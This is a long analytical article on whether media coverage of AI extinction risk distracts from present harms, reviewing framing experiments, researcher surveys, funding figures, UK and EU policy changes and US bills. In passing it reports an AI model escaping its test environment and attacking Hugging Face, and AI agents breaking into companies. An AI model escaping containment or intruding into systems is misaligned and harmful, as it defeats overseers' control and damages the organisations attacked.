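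Five headlines are also very little to read, and a longer argument may have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people before and after a science book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. But people who go to a book talk have usually chosen to hear the argument, so they may respond differently from people who come across it in the news. Without a control group, it is also hard to tell how much of any change the talk caused.

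Hoes and Gilardi ran their last study in 2024, more than two years before the news wave of September 2026. It therefore can't show whether five more headlines would have had little effect on people who had just spent weeks hearing about extinction, or whether those weeks of coverage had effects that five headlines did not.

### Pandora's box before ChatGPT

Researchers were testing frightening articles about AI well before chatbots became popular. Obozintsev (2018) gave 176 students different versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions, for *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware. One version used a "social progress" frame, in which the software helps doctors and nutritionists. Another used a "Pandora's box" frame, in which technology escapes control and leads to disaster. A third used both frames, and a fourth neither.

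The Pandora's box version warned that insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed, and that employers might give bored staff more work. These are worries about privacy and power, so the experiment has little to do with extinction, even though the label suggests runaway machines.

Neither frame by itself changed the students' emotions, their sense of AI's safety or their opinions of it. Only one result was significant: the two frames together affected how hopeful and enthusiastic students felt, and those who read both were the most positive. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the article more credible. That may be right, but the thesis includes more than 30 statistical tests, and chance alone would make one or two significant.

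Obozintsev also asked students what came to mind when they heard about AI. Most described a threat to humanity whichever version they had read, with answers like "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet", the computer system that tries to exterminate people in the *Terminator* films. An article about insurance fees may have been too weak to change ideas that students already had from films.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues repeated the test on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Paul Brewer had supervised Obozintsev's thesis. This time the Pandora's box frame mentioned extinction, in a single sentence saying AI "could spell the end of humanity". Respondents then gave their views on developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined these into a score from 0 to 4.

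People who saw no frame averaged 2.50, compared with 2.59 for those who saw the hopeful sentence and 2.41 for those who saw the frightening one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, but they did differ from each other. A study of 176 students would usually be too small to detect an effect of this size. People who saw both sentences averaged 2.55, no higher than those who saw only the hopeful one, so the advantage of a two-sided message did not reappear. The comparison isn't exact, because Obozintsev measured emotions while Bingaman and colleagues measured support.

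Some respondents also saw pictures. Images of Skynet's logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* films, made no significant difference by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants with the hopeful one. So a still from *2001: A Space Odyssey* might strengthen the effect of an alarming article, but it probably wouldn't do much above a neutral one.

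### Human-like wording and a "Doomsday" packet

Critics often object to journalists writing about AI as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes what readers believe. Between January and May 2026, they gave people seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half read a version that described the systems in human terms. It said experts did not understand how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

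People who had just read several pages of the wording had much the same opinions as people who hadn't. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm and whether people might lose control of AI. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The critics may still be right that the wording is misleading, and years of reading it could have an effect that one sitting doesn't.

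A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The researchers called this the Doomsday packet and included it to check that reading could change opinions at all. Reading it made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe.

Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change in opinion than no change. It was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising because the text was about catastrophe. The combined answers about whether AI would replace human workers showed little or no change, so reading the text didn't seem to make people take that nearer-term risk less seriously.

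The drop in confidence about testing may reflect a change in the questions. Readers answered one set of questions about testing before the packet and a different set afterwards, always in the same order. If people tend to answer the second set more pessimistically, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever they had read. Hou and colleagues could have accounted for this by comparing the Doomsday readers with the other groups, who answered the same questions, but they only tested whether the Doomsday group's own answers had changed. The result for society is more reliable because it comes from a single question.

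The Doomsday readers also used slightly more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation in their own words. The paper calls the evidence for this difference strong but reports a Bayes factor of only 2.7, and elsewhere it calls a factor of 2.9 weak.

### Fear, hope and regulation

Frightening readers is a different task from persuading them to support a policy. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk) describes an Oxford master's experiment that compared the two. The 1,200 American participants were either in a control group or read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The first covered only the risks, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

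The fear article raised the perceived risk most. Among its readers, 9 percent rated the existential risk as "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third as large as in the control group. The fear article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in developing some kinds of AI.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful one increased it most, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Even so, an automatically generated summary beneath the post contains the claim that a hopeful appeal creates "greater support for AI regulation". Johanna thinks the hopeful article did well partly because readers found it more credible and came to think that regulation would work.

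Hope can also reduce support for regulation. In an experiment with 2,142 participants, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made Americans less keen to regulate it and keener to subsidise it. The two results are compatible because the messages offered different kinds of hope. Johanna's readers learned that people were finding ways to control a danger, while the readers in the environmental experiment learned that the technology itself was beneficial. A newspaper that balanced its frightening stories with hopeful ones could therefore raise or lower support for regulation.

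Johanna asks people to treat the findings with caution, having "tested too many things without robust hypotheses". The study also used only one article for each emotion, so readers may have been responding to something else in the text, such as a convincing example.

### Whether frightened readers give up

When CSER researchers criticised coverage of the containment theorem in 2021, they worried that it would make readers think safety research was pointless. The fall in confidence among Hou and colleagues' Doomsday readers is the kind of change the researchers feared. Someone who doubts that companies can test AI for safety might conclude that nothing can be done, but they might equally conclude that companies shouldn't build it, which would give them a reason to act.

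Johanna found no sign that frightened readers withdrew. Readers of the fear article were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about AI's risks in the next six months. The hopeful article had a similar effect. These were small differences in intentions, and nobody checked six months later whether people had acted on them.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, advises communicators in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) to move away from stories of "inevitable harms" and explain how people can design AI differently. According to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its researchers tested messages on 8,255 people in interviews, group discussions and survey experiments between December 2022 and August 2024. The advice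 is mainly about harms such as bias, so it applies to fatalism about present harms as much as to fatalism about extinction.

### Which warnings people find most compelling

Campaigners want to know which warning will persuade people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

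Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with concrete harms. They suggest that talk of extinction fails because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI.

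This method required people to choose between messages, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. People chose messages about jobs more often than messages about extinction. That counts against the idea that extinction overshadows everything else, although choosing a message in a survey is different from noticing a story in a newspaper.

A forced choice shows only which message people prefer. Suppose 30 in 100 readers would sign a petition after reading a message about jobs, 29 after one about children and 28 after one about extinction. Almost all readers might pick the extinction message as the least compelling, even though it would bring in nearly as many signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that read no message, so they can't tell whether any of the messages would have made people more likely to act.

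Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message sharply lowered the mental health average. In it, someone recalled that AI had been "a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real. Respondents picked the theme's other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The extinction theme might have scored differently with three other messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their result in the abstract, where they call existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics". Later in the paper, they report that it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and second to last in some other groups. They also found in focus groups that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the most compelling theme might not be the one that gets people to contact a politician.

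All four researchers work in advocacy or campaigning, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously and hope that compulsory safety tests and other rules prompted by nearer harms will reduce it too, so they had no wish to make extinction look unimportant. But in its own research that June, Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, so the result suited its strategy.

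They also argued that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public. They made this argument ten months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and none of their respondents had heard about AI agents breaking into real companies. The same sentence about losing control might have sounded far less abstract a year later.

In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules appealed to all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Engagious didn't randomly assign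 some groups to hear the story without its ending, so nobody can tell from these tests whether the catastrophes added to its appeal or whether listeners were already convinced by then.

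## Effects on research priorities, funding and law

Talk of extinction could distract researchers, donors and lawmakers from AI's present harms even if it doesn't change ordinary readers' concerns. Since 2023, however, donors have put new money into work on both extinction and present harms, and lawmakers have taken up both. This gives little support to the simplest version of the claim, that work on present harms shrinks as work on extinction grows. It is much harder to tell whether news coverage influenced these decisions, because over the same years AI improved, AI agents broke into companies' computers, new donors appeared and governments changed.

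### What safety researchers study

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, while AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, privacy and other social effects of AI in use. Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), so the headlines of 2023 can't have created them.

News stories often treat AI safety research as research on extinction. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed papers, traced more from 11 influential ones, and selected 383 after reading the results. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example a program that mislabels a photograph because it is slightly blurred. Many others are about systems that people can't monitor properly or whose purpose the designers misunderstood. The rarest of the eight types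 of risk is "undesirable behavior", such as an AI tampering with its own reward signal. This type includes the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with existential risk could drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and could mislead the public about what the field does. It might also lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. In their review, they don't test whether any of this has happened.

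The search terms probably influenced the result. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and researchers who work on noisy data usually call their goal robustness. The review also left out most preprints and all discussion on forums like LessWrong, where people write about superintelligence far more often. The review is good evidence that a large body of ordinary safety engineering exists, but weaker evidence of that work's share of the field.

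The search ended on 1 November 2023. Peer review takes months, so most of these papers must have been started before that spring's open letters. They show what researchers were studying before the coverage could have influenced their work.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and lesser ones. The definition of "AI safety" matters for any claim that it distracts from present harms, because under a broad definition, an "AI safety" grant might pay for a more reliable medical scanner.

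### Two fields that seldom meet

Extinction coverage might also have driven AI safety and AI ethics research apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. If two equally large groups chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

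The divide between safety and ethics research may be narrower than Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest. They classified authors as safety, ethics or mixed by counting keywords in their papers, and 51 percent of the authors in the network were mixed. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' stayed within the field. Those two percentages match the overall figure of 83.1 percent exactly if the network contains only two groups, so they seem to have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned them to one side. Leaving them out would make the fields look more separate than they are, because mixed authors work in both.

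Contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1 percent of authors appear in 58 percent of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration comes from how academics collaborate in general.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,536 AI ethics and AI safety papers, published up to July 2025, on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model placed 95.4 percent in a category called disengagement. Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, contained outright attacks on the other field. Such attacks were more common in ethics papers than in safety papers, for instance the argument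 that fear of losing control rests on the assumption that AI works better than it usually does.

The paper describes "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could be scored as disengaged for saying little or nothing about the other field. Someone writing about errors in facial recognition has no obligation to discuss superintelligence. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

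These results suggest that the quarrel seen in newspapers rarely appears in research papers, where the two fields mostly ignore each other. They share problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak regulation. Neither study measured the gap before and after the 2023 coverage, so neither can show that the coverage widened it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding may be one of the main causes of the hostility, but they did not study its role.

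### What researchers say worries them

Opinions can change faster than publications, so surveys might detect an effect sooner. In June and July 2024, about a year after the statement on extinction, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand:

| Worry | Share of answers |
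|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the 3 percent of researchers who named existential risk with its prominence in the media, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Answers were so varied that no worry came close to a majority, and bias, a central subject of AI ethics research, was named only slightly more often than existential risk. Existential risk and control together account for up to 7.4 percent of answers. In the 27-country count of news articles, the category that combined extinction with loss of control appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles that mentioned any harm. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an article can mention several harms and each researcher was asked for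 one, but they give no sign that press coverage differed greatly from researchers' concerns.

Only about 5 percent of the people invited completed the survey. It also didn't measure how likely respondents thought extinction was, and a researcher who put the chance at 5 percent could still worry most about fraud.

Repeated surveys are better for detecting change, and they suggest that researchers' support for safety work rose before the 2023 coverage. In 2016, 47 percent of machine-learning researchers thought AI safety should be prioritized more than it was. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68 percent in a later survey, but warned that the two surveys may have defined safety differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported 70 percent in the AI Impacts survey of late 2023 and found no substantial change since 2022.

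The share of surveyed researchers who wanted AI safety research to get more priority was steady at about 70 percent before and after the open letters of 2023, which is evidence against a large effect on researchers. But respondents were asked whether safety should get more priority than it had at the time. If its priority had risen by late 2023, a steady 70 percent would mean that researchers wanted it to be higher than they had wanted before. Some respondents also saw examples of safety research that included policy work on spreading AI's benefits, so they could support it without fearing extinction.

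Critics think such surveys attract unrepresentative respondents. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey because many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that it asked half of its respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation. It also calculates that people who dropped out partway could hardly have changed the median, but this calculation doesn't cover people who, like Dietterich, never started.

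Specialists in AI risk rank the two kinds of danger side by side. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, letting them read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. Out of 24 risks, the experts expected the most severe harm over five years from these:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself
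- competition between developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false information

The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so it could fall far short of extinction. When asked to assume practical precautions, they still put five risks above 10 percent, including unemployment and environmental harm. The experts volunteered for three rounds of questions about AI risk, so they may be unusually worried about it, but their worries don't follow the division between extinction and present harms that is common in the news.

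Events can also change expert opinion without news coverage. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey of national security specialists that closed before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026. The researchers expected that the incidents would have affected the answers if they had happened earlier.

### Money for safety and money for ethics

Funding for AI safety is growing very fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders:

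| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| The other nine | about $62 million | about $338 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough because many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses, some money is counted twice when funders give to each other, and two of the nine smaller funders have no figure for 2025. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people, which most critics would call a present harm, and the foundation hadn't published a list of its grants by November. Even without these two funders, the total would almost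 quadruple, from about $157 million to $602 million.

The effect of news coverage on funding for work on existential risk from AI is unclear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports such work, distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, so two years of prominent warnings brought no lasting increase. In the fund's main round of 2026, its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, is paying $34.1 million, about as much as the whole fund gave in 2025. The rest comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who joined as a second donor, and his decision explains nearly all of the increase in 2026. News coverage may have influenced that decision, but so may the rapid progress of AI.

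The timing of a funding announcement can also wrongly suggest that news coverage prompted it. Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a programme for founding new AI safety organisations, on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Such a programme takes more than a day to design, but on a chart of news coverage and funding it would look like a response.

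Funding for work on present harms was already substantial, and it has grown too. An earlier article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy put commitments to ethical AI at "hundreds of millions" of dollars. The Ford Foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant to $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

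A newer coalition of foundations, Humanity AI, has committed $500 million, according to Granted, a company that helps people find grants. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes pooled grants for subjects such as democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education. Humanity AI may take years to spend the $500 million, so the figure can't be compared directly with one year's safety grants. Safety funders still appear to be giving considerably more.

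That gap is not evidence that funding moved from one field to the other. The largest donors are different people with different aims, and Moskovitz would probably not have spent the same money on addressing bias in recruitment software. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, so AI safety is more likely to compete for its budget with causes outside AI than with work on AI's present harms. This fits Agar and Vilaça's suspicion that worry about superintelligence displaces worry about other problems, such as climate change, more than it displaces worry about today's AI. Supporting the distraction hypothesis would require evidence that a donor who had funded work on present harms, or was about to, funded work on extinction risk instead.

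### Five indicators from 2023

Late in 2023, someone who worked in AI governance, and who felt closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, examined whether concern about existential risk had taken attention or resources away from AI's present harms. The analysis used five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants for work on present harms, and the history of environmentalism. It found some reason to think that this had not yet happened, although none of the five indicators was conclusive.

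The policy evidence was mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which counts against the claim that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The author accepted this as some evidence of distraction, but thought there was good reason for an international summit to focus on global dangers.

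The author used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 related topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten showed no clear effect. Interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise with interest in existential risk, while interest in copyright and in "AI ethics" seemed to fall. The author mentioned copyright as a possible exception but not AI ethics, where the estimated fall was smaller. All these estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the author admitted was unrealistic. For example, a court case about copyright could have changed interest in copyright without changing interest in existential risk.

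Prominent AI ethics advocates gained followers faster during and after the extinction coverage than before it. This might be because journalists called them for a response, which would be a form of mutual support, or it might equally be because ChatGPT had made everyone who talked about AI more famous. The grants are stronger evidence because a foundation has to give up money to make them, but organisations often plan grants many months ahead. An analysis from 2023 could rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but not a slow decline.

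### A British institute changes its name

The British government dropped bias, a present harm, from its description of the AI Safety Institute's work. When the institute was founded in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", The Independent reported. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. UK government officials wrote in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

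Kyle insisted in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, the government said in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, dealt with bias. If this is right, the change did little to work on bias beyond removing a mention of it. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

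The institute's stated priorities shifted from bias to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than to extinction. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. People already use AI for fraud and to make abusive images, so the government moved attention from some present harms to others. Ministers also mentioned loss of control, warning in the written statement that risks might come "from the models themselves", but they put it after crime and national security.

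In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle also told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He may have had polls or news stories in mind, but the phrase could as easily have been a polite justification for a decision made on other grounds. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government since 2023 and wanted AI to produce economic growth. It announced the new name together with an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services. The changes in government and economic policy are enough to explain the decision without extinction coverage.

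### New laws and postponed ones

In 2026, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act, strengthened the law against one present harm and delayed protection from others. It bans AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission announced that month. The amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, where critics of extinction talk most often find discrimination.

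Neither the delay to duties for high-risk systems nor the ban on nudification apps is good evidence about whether news coverage of superintelligence distracts from present harms, though the delay could be cited for that claim and the ban against it. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, so the September wave of coverage can't have caused it. Cost is a simpler explanation for why the amendment delayed the duties but banned the apps. The duties affect thousands of ordinary businesses, which have reason to ask for more time, while few respectable companies would defend a nudification app.

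American lawmakers have turned their attention to the most powerful AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to others. This liability could help victims of ordinary failures. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so they would leave existing state protections against present harms in place.

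The timing fits with extinction coverage having influenced Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised his own bill within days of Coxon's resignation. But senators also had other reasons to regulate AI. AI agents had broken into real companies that summer, and in November candidates faced voters angry about jobs and data centers. Showing that the proposals displaced work on present harms would also require finding bills on bias, fraud or deepfakes that lost time or support because of them.

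### What a convincing test would need

To test convincingly whether news about extinction distracts from AI's present harms, researchers need to compare places that received different amounts of that news for reasons unrelated to AI. They also need a measure that can reveal a trade-off, and they should decide in advance which result would count as distraction.

Suppose that during two weeks of extinction news, 25 American states have a large local story, such as a flood or a governor's trial, that pushes AI off the front pages. The other 25 don't. Researchers count the bills on bias, fraud and deepfakes that leave committee in the legislative sessions before and after. These are invented averages for each state:

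| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy extinction coverage | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Large local story instead | 5 | 9 | +4 |

The coverage seems to have left each state with two fewer bills on present harms than it would otherwise have had. The first row shows that the number of these bills rose, but the second row suggests that it would have risen by four without the coverage. The increase in the first row therefore doesn't show that nobody was distracted.

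Chance could still explain this. If the change in bills typically varies between states by about four (the standard deviation), the calculation is as follows:

1. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 4 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 1.1 bills.
2. The 95 percent interval runs from about 4.2 bills lost to 0.2 gained. It includes zero, so the result isn't significant.
3. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real loss of two bills, researchers would need about 63 states in each group. America has only 50 in all, so they would have to combine at least three waves of coverage.

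A flood could also leave legislators with less time for any AI bill, which would hide some of the distraction. Researchers could check this by counting bills on an unrelated subject, such as road safety, and should also count bills on superintelligence and powerful models. If states with heavy coverage passed fewer bills on present harms but more on superintelligence and powerful models, attention to extinction would be the likely reason. If they passed fewer of both, something else probably took up legislators' time.

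Legislators everywhere watch national television, so this design would measure only the effect of additional local coverage. A foundation could run a cleaner test by randomly choosing half of its own grant reviewers to read a week of news stories about AI causing human extinction. It would then ask every reviewer to divide the same $10 million among the same proposals, some on controlling advanced AI and others on bias or fraud. The reviewers couldn't give more to one kind of work without giving less to another, whereas people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated each danger separately.
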